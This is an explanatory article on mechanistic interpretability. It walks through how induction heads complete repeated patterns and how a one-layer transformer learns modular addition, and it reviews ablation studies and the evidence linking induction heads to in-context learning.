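# Induction heads and modular addition: two well-understood circuits in small transformers

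## What is a circuit in a transformer, and what do these two circuits compute?

Induction heads and the modular-addition circuit are two computations that researchers have traced in detail inside small transformers. A transformer is the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. For example, after an unusual surname has appeared once in full, the head helps the network complete it the next time. The modular-addition circuit adds two whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, as a clock does with hours. Both circuits arose during training rather than being programmed by people. Training adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that define its computation) until its outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers then studied the weights to work out the method each circuit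 uses.

This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural interpretability, which treats the network as a black box and examines only inputs and outputs. The difference matters even for a task as small as addition modulo 113, which has only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Someone could check every answer a trained network gives and find them all correct, but still not know whether the network stores a table of answers or follows a rule.

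### From a token to a prediction

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a study from the AI safety group Redwood Research, illustrates induction heads with a common example from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. The passage introduces "Mr. Dursley", describes him, and breaks off at "Mrs. Durs". "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the network has to predict the token that follows "urs".

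Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the network learns in training. The embedding of "urs" starts off the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running vector, one for each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer in a standard transformer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron), and its effect on the stream is a sum:

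stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. The vector has perhaps hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Because the stream is a sum, each component's contribution is a single term, which makes the network much easier to analyze.

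After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at "urs" into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If "ley" had a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9, it is about 0.11. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss over many such predictions.

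Elhage's group begins with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. Its logits depend only on the current token. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but after the token "urs" it makes the same prediction whether or not "Dursley" appeared earlier in the text. To use the earlier mention, a transformer has to move information from one position to another, and attention heads do this.

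### Attention heads and MLP layers

An attention head uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. Below, x_i denotes the stream at the current position, and x_j denotes the stream at position j, which is the current position or an earlier one.

1. For each position j, the head takes the dot product of the current query, W_Q x_i, with the key at j, W_K x_j. It divides by the square root of the length of these vectors, which gives an attention score.
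2. A softmax over the scores gives attention weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to 1. A head "attends" to a position when it puts a large weight on it.
3. The head averages the values W_V x_j using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

The four matrices in these steps act only in pairs. The score depends on the product of W_Q (transposed) and W_K, while the content that the head moves depends on the product of W_O and W_V. Elhage and colleagues therefore split each head into two parts. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what the head copies from there and how that changes the logits.

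Researchers can study the two circuits separately. If they record the attention weights from one run and hold them fixed in a second, the logits of an attention-only transformer become a linear function of the input tokens. This ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the paper sets aside for simplicity. In a one-layer model, multiplying out each circuit's matrices with the embedding and unembedding gives a table over pairs of tokens. These tables are appealing because their rows and columns are labelled with ordinary words, but they are huge. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one OV table has about 2.5 billion entries.

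The MLP layer applies the same operation at every position and moves no information between positions. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream at one position and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. In the modular-addition network this function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer then multiplies the neurons' outputs by a second weight matrix and adds the resulting vector to the stream.

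MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer and have been harder to understand than attention layers. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of the models in which they first described induction heads, and called their lack of progress on these layers a major weakness of the work. The addition network has an MLP layer, and any account of how the network adds has to include that layer's neurons.

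### What counts as a circuit

The essay *Zoom In* (Distill, 2020) defined a circuit as a computational subgraph of a neural network, made up of features and the weights that connect them. Features are directions in the space of a layer's activations. The definition has since widened. For Barez and colleagues, the nodes may also be whole components, such as attention heads or MLP layers, and the edges represent the flow of information between them. In both versions, a circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. Researchers use the term a little loosely. A QK circuit is part of a single attention head, whereas the induction circuit includes heads in two different layers.

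Finding and explaining a circuit is often compared to reverse engineering software. A compiled program is a long sequence of machine instructions without the programmer's names and comments, but an engineer can sometimes reconstruct readable source code from it. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network's weights to these compiled instructions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: decompose the network into components, describe what each one does, and check that the descriptions are right. The third step is easy to neglect because a description can sound plausible and match a handful of examples even when the network computes its answer in some other way.

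Much of the checking relies on ablation, removing or replacing part of a network's computation to see what depends on it. The simplest version sets a component's output to zero. That can give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input rather than the loss of the component. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated text.

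The Redwood study did the last of these on a transformer with two attention layers and eight heads in each. It replaced the outputs of two heads that looked like induction heads with the outputs the same heads produce on a random other passage. The loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers had picked the test examples by their final token, favouring tokens after which repetition is a useful guide, so the effect on ordinary text would probably be smaller. The rise shows that the two heads matter for these predictions, but not what they compute.

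Barez and colleagues separate two claims that an ablation can support. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is given replacement values. The Redwood result is evidence only of necessity.

### Continuing a repeated name

When token A occurs again in a text after an earlier A was followed by token B, an induction head predicts B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) writes this as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In the Dursley passage, A is "urs" and B is "ley". The name comes from inductive reasoning: B followed A once, so it will probably do so again. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to make this prediction.

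The rule holds for any A and B, so a network that applies it can complete a surname that never occurred in its training data, provided the name has already appeared in the current text. "Dursley" illustrates the rule but is a poor test of it, because a network trained on text from the internet may well have seen the name before and could complete it from memory. Both Elhage and colleagues and Olsson and colleagues therefore also used repeated sequences of random tokens, where memory of ordinary language does not help.

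### Adding on a circle

Modular arithmetic is counting on a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a dial numbered from 0 to 112. The ordinary sum of 100 and 50 is 150, and subtracting one full turn of 113 leaves 37, which is the sum modulo 113.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task. The input has three tokens, "a b =", and the network produces 113 logits at the equals sign, one for each possible answer. The network receives the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols. Nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50, so the network must learn any ordering it uses from the examples. The main training set contained 30% of all the pairs, roughly 3,800 sums.

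Sines and cosines are the natural way to describe positions on such a dial. If the numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, the number a sits at a/113 of a full turn, with coordinates cos(2πa/113) and sin(2πa/113). This is frequency 1, because counting through all the numbers goes round the circle once. At frequency k, each step is k times as long, so the coordinates become cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), and counting through the numbers goes round the circle k times. Since 113 is prime, no two numbers land on the same spot for any k from 1 to 112.

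The frequency determines which numbers end up close together. At frequency 14, each step covers 14/113 of a turn, or about 45 degrees, so 0 and 1 are well apart. Eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, which puts 8 right beside 0. Frequencies k and 113 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, so there are 56 distinct frequencies.

A Fourier transform expresses any list of 113 values, one per number, as a constant plus sines and cosines at these 56 frequencies. Most lists need all of them. When Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to their network's embeddings, only six frequencies contributed appreciably, which was an early sign that the network was using trigonometry to add.

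### How the two discoveries came about

The induction head was the first of the two circuits to be described, in a paper by Elhage and colleagues that the AI company Anthropic published on 22 December 2021. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chris Olah, who led the project, discovered the heads. The models in the paper had at most two layers. On 8 March 2022, Olsson and colleagues, a largely overlapping group at Anthropic, published a study that used 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They proposed a much broader hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning (improvement at prediction from the text in the prompt, with no change to the weights) in transformers of every size.

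The work on modular addition grew out of a separate puzzle. In January 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that small transformers sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training examples perfectly. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the team at OpenAI found the effect by accident after leaving a small network to train far longer than usual. They called it grokking, after Robert Heinlein's science-fiction word for understanding something completely.

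Their best-known example is a network trained on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. To show how late the change can come, the team ran this extreme case without weight decay, a pressure towards small weights that they found very effective at helping networks generalise. Grokking was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise; with more data, the two accuracy curves tended to rise together.

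Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained to add modulo 97. The numbers formed a ring, with each number next to the one 8 higher, but they did not investigate the mechanism further. A circle at frequency 12 would produce that order, because adding 1 moves a number 12/97 of a turn around the circle, so adding 8 moves it 96/97 of a turn, almost back to where it started.

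In January 2023, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan, Tom Lieberum, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt published a full account of how their one-layer network adds modulo 113. Nanda had been a core contributor to the first Anthropic paper and was by then an independent researcher. The network fitted its training sums early on, but it needed around 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other sums right.

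## How does an induction head complete a repeated pattern?

In the Dursley passage, the text breaks off at "urs", and the network needs to copy the first "ley" because it followed an earlier "urs". An attention head can find that "ley" only if the key at its position contains information about the "urs" before it. Elhage and colleagues found that two heads in successive layers make this possible. A previous-token head writes information about each token into the next position. The induction head then attends to positions where that information matches the current token.

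### Why one layer is not enough

After the sequence A B C A, the network should predict B. In the first attention layer, the stream at each position holds only that position's own token, so the query at the final A depends on A and the key at B depends on B. Their score is one entry in the head's table of token pairs, and it is the same whether or not B came directly after A in this text. Position numbers do not help, because they do not identify the token that came before. The head could attend to the earlier A instead, since the query and key would then come from the same token, but it could only copy A from there.

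One-layer models use cruder patterns, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. A head at one token attends to a particular earlier token and raises the probability of a particular next one. Most heads in their one-layer models use these patterns for copying. After the fragment "R", for instance, some heads attend to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph", the rest of the name. Unlike an induction head, such a head relies on a particular combination of tokens learned in training, so it could not do the same for a new surname. Skip-trigrams also produce odd errors, because one computation determines where the head attends and a separate one determines what it outputs. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

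*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) compared one-layer and two-layer transformers on artificial text. Within each sequence, each of a few trigger characters had a fixed successor, but the successors changed between sequences, so the model had to infer them from earlier in the sequence. When a trigger reappeared, a one-layer transformer predicted its successor correctly about 55% of the time. A two-layer transformer reached 95% when the triggers varied between sequences and over 99% when they stayed the same.

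*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) also proves that one layer scales badly. The proof uses a sequence of slots, each holding a marker and a bit (0 or 1). One marker is a question mark and the rest are zeros. The sequence ends in a second question mark, so the correct output is the bit that followed the first one. In a one-layer transformer, the keys and values at the bits cannot depend on which marker is the question mark. The information that the heads at the final position collect from the bits must therefore be enough to recover every bit, since the question mark could be in any slot. So the number of heads, times the embedding dimension, times the bits of numerical precision, must grow in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, the number of heads and the embedding dimension can stay fixed while the precision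 grows with the logarithm of the length.

The bound describes how the required model size grows with text length, and it does not rule out a one-layer solution for short texts. The models that Elhage's group studied typically had 12 heads, 768 dimensions and a context of 2,048 tokens, which easily satisfies the bound. For models of that size, the experiments are better evidence than the bound.

*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) describes a small change to attention that lets a head's keys and values shift between neighbouring positions, and proves that a single layer with one such head can do induction. An ordinary transformer gets the same shift from a head in an earlier layer.

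### The two heads, step by step

In a two-layer transformer, the sequence A B C A passes through the circuit as follows.

1. At each position, the previous-token head in the first layer attends to the position before. It can do this by position alone. In Elhage and colleagues' models, sine and cosine waves encode the positions, so moving one place along the text is a rotation. The query and key matrices can build in that rotation, which makes each query match the key one place back.
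2. The head's OV circuit writes the previous token into the stream, in directions that the current token's embedding hardly uses. The vector at B now records both "this is B" and "A came before".
3. In the second layer, the induction head at the final A forms a query from A. It forms its keys from the records of preceding tokens, so the query matches the key at B.
4. The head attends to B and reads "this is B" from the stream there. Its OV circuit raises the logit of B as the next token.

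Suppose a match gives an attention score of 5 and everything else gives 0.

| Position | Token | Token before it | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The softmax exponentiates each score, so B's becomes about 148.4 (*e* to the power of 5) and the other three become 1. B's share of the attention is therefore 148.4/151.4, or about 0.98. If full attention to a token would add 10 to its logit, the head adds about 9.8 to B's logit, 0.13 to A's (because A occurs twice) and 0.07 to C's.

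In a longer text, the other positions together take a larger share of the attention. Among 2,048 positions, a single match with a score of 5 would get only about 7% of the attention, and its score would have to be about 11.5 to restore its share to 98%. Real induction heads must also attend somewhere when nothing matches. In Elhage and colleagues' models, they attend to a special token at the start of the text, where the value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the stream.

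### The attention scores written out

The same account can be read from the equations. Write e_j for the embedding of the token at position j, W_QK for the product of W_Q (transposed) and W_K, and W_OV for the product of W_O and W_V. After a first layer with a single head, the stream at position j is

x_j = e_j + m_j, where m_j = Σ_n A_jn W_OV e_n

Here m_j is what the head moved to position j from the positions n it attended to. A second-layer head computes the score between the current position i and position j as x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, which expands into four terms.

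| Term | Notation in the paper | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| e_iᵀ W_QK e_j | Id ⊗ Id ⊗ W | the two tokens themselves |
| e_iᵀ W_QK m_j | Id ⊗ A ⊗ W | the current token with what the first head moved to j |
| m_iᵀ W_QK e_j | A ⊗ Id ⊗ W | what the first head moved to i with the token at j |
| m_iᵀ W_QK m_j | A ⊗ A ⊗ W | what the first head moved to both positions |

In the paper's notation, the first factor describes how information for the query moves between positions, and the second does the same for the key. Id, the identity, means nothing moves. The third factor, which differs from row to row, is a table of scores for pairs of tokens. More heads in the first layer add more terms of the same four types.

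A one-layer model has only the first term. Induction uses the second, with a previous-token head supplying the attention pattern. Such a head puts all its weight on position j − 1, so m_j is simply W_OV e_(j−1), and the term becomes Id ⊗ A(previous) ⊗ W, with

W = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E

where W_E is the embedding matrix, W_OV belongs to the first head and W_QK to the second. The rows of this table stand for the current token and the columns for the token just before position j. For the head to do induction, the entries where the two tokens are the same must be large. The worked example corresponds to a table with 5 along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

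The second term is called K-composition, because the earlier head's output helps form the later head's keys. The third is called Q-composition, because that output helps form the queries. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition, the later head copies what the earlier one wrote, which changes what the later head moves but not where it attends. Two heads composed in this way act like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, if two previous-token heads are in successive layers, the second can copy what the first wrote and so deliver the token from two places back. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, so virtual heads could matter a lot in deep networks.

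All three kinds of composition occur in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) illustrates two of them with the text "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A head that detects the repeated name sends a signal to inhibition heads through their values. The inhibition heads then alter the queries of a later head that copies names, which makes that head attend less to "John". The paper's example of the third kind, K-composition, is the induction circuit.

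### Measuring composition, and a correction

To find out which heads in a trained model work together, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the relevant weight matrices and measured the size of the product. For K-composition the measure is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The measure is zero if the later head ignores every direction that the earlier head writes to. It cannot exceed 1, as the LessWrong post *formalizing composition* explains, because the norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms. For Q-composition W_QK is transposed, and for V-composition the later head's own W_OV takes its place. Even random matrices overlap a little, so the group subtracted the average value for random matrices of the same shape.

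"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" includes a diagram of how attention heads compose in a two-layer model. Only K-composition stood out, and it linked a single first-layer head to a few second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and a little to the current token and the one two places back.

That diagram was partly wrong because of a bug, which the group later found in a library it had written to speed up calculations on these matrices. The library moved the last factor of a product to the front. This preserves some quantities, such as the eigenvalues, but can change the Frobenius norm, since a product can be zero in one order and not in the other. In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but other heads compose as well. Two of the induction heads also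 rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The minimal circuit is therefore still there, but it is only part of what the model's induction heads use. In later tests on its own two-layer model, Redwood Research also found the simple account incomplete.

The measure has been less useful in larger models. Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads already known to interact in GPT-2 Small did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The scores became much clearer when they split each head's matrix into parts that each read from one direction and write to one direction. This worked for Q- and V-composition but not for K-composition, the kind that induction heads use.

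Ablation gives more direct evidence that one head depends on another. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to label an image after seeing two labelled examples. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and any one of them, without the other two, could give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were many-to-many and highly redundant. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, although that head could reach 98% with the rest of its layer switched off. Removing heads one at a time could therefore easily suggest that none of them mattered much.

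*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) applied a similar test to three larger language models, removing eight or nine previous-token heads from each. Accuracy on artificial repeated patterns fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B, while removing comparable random heads did not lower it. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also lowered it to 1.3%. These results fit the two-head account but add little support for it because the starting accuracies were so low.

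### Testing the account

Elhage and colleagues first noticed the behaviour in attention patterns on the opening paragraph of Harry Potter. Because one familiar paragraph is weak evidence, they also tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token.

This confirms what the heads attend to but does not show how they find it, so the group examined the weights. If the account is right, two tables must give higher scores to pairs of identical tokens. One is the matching table W in the QK circuit, and the other is the table in the OV circuit that links each attended token to the output logits. Both are too large to inspect by eye, so the group summarised them with eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.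 When the factor is positive, some weighted combination of tokens raises its own scores. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. In this model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in both circuits.

Positive eigenvalues do not quite prove copying. The matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first diagonal entry is negative, so the first token lowers its own score. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues mean only that tokens raise their own scores on average, which is all that Elhage and colleagues claim. They also checked individual entries by hand and tried other definitions of copying, which supported the same conclusion.

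The group acknowledged that its test might be circular, because it had selected these heads for their unusually large K-composition and was now testing their K-composition term. It argued that a large term need not be positive, and that the selection did not favour positive OV circuits either. The bug complicates this slightly, because the faulty calculation accidentally measured how far an induction head's query draws on the same directions that the previous-token head writes to, which is close to what the theory predicts. The selection was therefore closer to the test than the group knew. The argument still holds, because a norm cannot be negative and so contains no information about sign. The bug did not affect the eigenvalue results.

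The group also tested whether virtual heads mattered collectively, since none had looked important individually. They ran the model once and saved its attention patterns. In a second run, they held those patterns fixed and saved what each head would have written, but added nothing to the stream. This left only the direct path from embedding to output. A third run added the saved outputs to the stream, which allowed paths through one head but not through two. The loss was only slightly higher than the full model's, so virtual heads contributed little in this model. Most of the benefit from attention came from single heads in the second layer. Because the attention patterns stayed fixed throughout, the experiment tests only V-composition, not the other two kinds.

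A more demanding test is to build the circuit from the description and see whether it works. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Survives the Reset*, using a 12-layer language model with 127 million parameters. They wrote previous-token heads and induction heads by hand into its otherwise random weights, then trained it on 30 million words of English. They evaluated the result by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

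| Starting point | Perplexity after 30 million words (median of three runs) |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 88.4 |
| Layers already trained on 100 million words of English, with new embeddings | 70.9 |
| Random weights plus the hand-built circuit | 70.5 |

The hand-built circuit gave the model the full head start that earlier training would have given it. The designers used some measurements from the trained model to set up the circuit, but copied none of its weights. The head start is temporary, because a model that starts from random weights soon forms its own induction heads.

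The study also found that the previous-token heads in this network relied on a constant vector that the first MLP layer adds at every position. Attention-only models have no such layer. When the team set the layer's output to zero, the main previous-token head's attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and the induction head that the team tracked stopped working. When the team instead replaced the output with its average, which keeps the constant and discards everything else, both heads kept working.

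### Other ways to find the match

A transformer can also do induction by copying a position instead of a token. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic published the original paper, includes this method as an exercise called "pointer arithmetic". In A B C A, a first-layer head at the final A attends to the earlier A and copies its position, 1, into the final A's residual stream. A second-layer head rotates the sines and cosines that encode this position one step forward, which gives a query for position 2, and so attends to B. This is Q-composition, because the second head's query is built from the first head's output.

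The pointer method works only if position information is in the residual stream, where an OV circuit can copy it. Elhage and colleagues' models add the position waves just before computing queries and keys, so the residual stream doesn't carry them. This is a further reason to think the heads in the original model use K-composition. Rotary embeddings, which are widely used, also bypass the residual stream by applying position directly to queries and keys. The walkthrough *induction heads illustrated* notes that transformers can apparently work out positions for themselves and might then use pointers, though its author knew of no case of this. It adds that induction heads of this type seem to form less easily.

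Many induction heads match more than one token. In the text "X A B … Y A C … X A", both B and C have followed A, so a head that matches only A divides its attention equally between them. A head that also matches the X before A favors B. If each matching token adds 5 to the score, B scores 10 and C scores 5, so after the softmax B gets about 148 times as much attention as C. Elhage and colleagues saw signs of this in other two-layer models, where a first-layer head attended further back than the previous token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency in ordinary language models, where two matching tokens drew more than twice the attention of one, and three drew more still.

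A transformer does not need more layers to match a longer stretch of text. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) defines a head of order k as one that attends most strongly to exactly those positions whose preceding k tokens match the last k tokens of the text. It proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, MLPs and layer normalisation can contain such a head for any k. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but does not show whether training finds them when k is greater than 1.

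Shorter matches also affect the prediction, because a softmax never gives a position exactly zero weight. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that this can help when the full context has occurred rarely or not at all. A head with moderate scores then blends in evidence from partial matches, much as older statistical language models fell back on shorter phrases.

The circuit takes another form in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. The hidden token cannot supply the query, so the model must use the neighbouring tokens instead. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, found that first-layer heads copy the neighbours on each side into the hidden position and into every other position. Later heads compare the neighbours copied into the hidden position with those copied into the other positions.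 This comparison is the fourth term in the expansion, A ⊗ A ⊗ W. A repeated passage raised the log-probability of the correct token by 0.03 when no neighbours matched, by 2.28 with one matching neighbour on each side, and by 4.29 with two on each side. More neighbours added almost nothing.

### The circuit in its smallest form

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, to read a list of items and labels and give the label for an item that had appeared earlier in the list. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens and 32 positions, the weight tables were small enough to display in full. Apart from some noise, each was close to zero except along one diagonal line. In the first layer, the line ran just below the diagonal of the table that compares positions with positions, so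 each position attended to the one before. In the second layer, the line linked each token with the copy of the same token that the first head had moved. The line in the output table made the network answer with the token that the second head retrieved.

To explain this pattern, the team simplified the network further and had each layer store its output separately instead of adding it to the stream. They proved that, if all weights start at zero and the data favour no particular direction, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. Only three of these changes ended up large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one matches the query with that item, and one outputs the label. A network whose weights could change only in these three ways learned the task just as well, and slightly sooner.

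Whether the table has one clean diagonal, so that every token is treated alike, depends on the training data. In Bietti and colleagues' artificial text, the induction head worked for any repeated character when the trigger characters varied between sequences, but only for the triggers themselves when they were the same in every sequence.

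## Do induction heads account for in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. Whether they were right depends partly on what "in-context learning" means. They used the term for a model's tendency to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Many other researchers use it for few-shot learning, in which the model sees several solved examples of a task in its prompt and has to solve another. Olsson and colleagues chose the first meaning because it does not depend on which tasks researchers pick.

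### The hypothesis

Literal copying could not explain abilities as broad as translation, so the hypothesis includes a looser form of induction, [A*][B*] … [A] → [B], where A* resembles A and B* resembles B. For example, A* and A might be the same word in two languages, as might B* and B.

The group could not yet trace induction heads through the weights of models with MLP layers. It therefore defined them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head has two properties:

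- Prefix matching: the head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token or of the last few tokens.
- Copying: the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model that benefits from context has a negative score, though researchers usually quote the size of the drop. A drop of 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) means the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

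Olsson and colleagues made six arguments and rated the strength of each for different kinds of model. They considered the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning strong in small models and medium in large ones. They rated the evidence for the bolder claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, as follows.

| Argument | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
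|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| A change to the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No data |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | Not rated | Not rated | Plausibility |
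| The known mechanism ought to help | Weak, mechanistic | Not rated | Not rated |
| Large models resemble small ones in these measurements | Not rated | Not rated | Analogy |

The claim attracted attention because of what it implied for large models, and that is where its support was weakest.

### A sudden change early in training

The 34 transformers in the study ranged from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Those with more than one layer abruptly got better at using context between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens (somewhat earlier in the small models). Before this, the loss at the 500th token of the context was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period. The ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads and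 never gained much from context.

The predictions that changed were also the ones that induction should affect. In the opening of Harry Potter, the models became better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues cautioned that the two changes might have a shared cause. For example, the model might be learning at that point to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction and many other mechanisms possible. They also noted that they had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so two changes could look simultaneous when they were not.

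The score could also stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes. The loss at token 50 keeps falling as training continues, so the model has to keep improving at token 500 to maintain the gap. Other mechanisms might produce that improvement. The group therefore considered its case stronger for the moment of the sudden change than for the end of training.

### Smeared keys and ablations

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction no longer needed a previous-token head. In the "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key at position j with the key before it:

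new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Each head has its own learned number α, which σ turns into a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is 0, each position has the key of the token before it. A single head can then match the current A with an earlier A and attend to the B that followed it.

With this change, a one-layer model showed the sudden improvement, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and a two-layer model showed it earlier than usual. If induction were only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement might have come early and the rest at the usual time. The result shows that access to the preceding token is enough to produce the improvement. It is weaker evidence about induction specifically, because smeared keys would also help any other computation that matches pairs of neighbouring tokens. It also doesn't settle whether large models have further mechanisms.

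The most direct evidence came from the group's ablations of attention heads at various stages of training. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Small models with MLP layers gave similar results, but these are harder to interpret because removing a head also changes what the later MLP layers receive. One six-layer model had an induction head whose removal improved the score. The group did not ablate heads in its full-scale models.

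### Copying in larger models

For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on examples. They described three heads in their 40-layer model that met the definition of an induction head on random tokens. One copied text literally. Another attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Its copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the literal copier.

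The third head handled an artificial classification task. Each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination of categories, as in "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". When the model had to predict the number, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, compared with about 25% if attention were spread evenly over the four combinations. These examples make the looser form of induction plausible, but they do not show how much the model depends on it.

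Even literal copying involves more parts of the network in larger models than in two-layer ones. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, used a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by a copy of itself, slightly shrank the input vector of one token, and measured the effect on later positions. In the early layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the effect on the second copy was greatest at the same token. In deeper layers it was greatest one position earlier, where the model has to predict that token. This shift took place over several layers in the second half of the network, and attention and MLP layers contributed almost equally to the final signal.

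*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) also found a large role for MLP layers. It removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models and tested how well they completed repeated sequences. The effect was clear in three models but weak in the GPT-2 family. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, removing the head lowered the copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16. Removing one head is a weak test where other heads can do the same job, but the MLP result shows that a model needs more than attention heads to copy.

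Removing all the induction heads has a much larger effect. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed them from three language models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

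### Few-shot tasks

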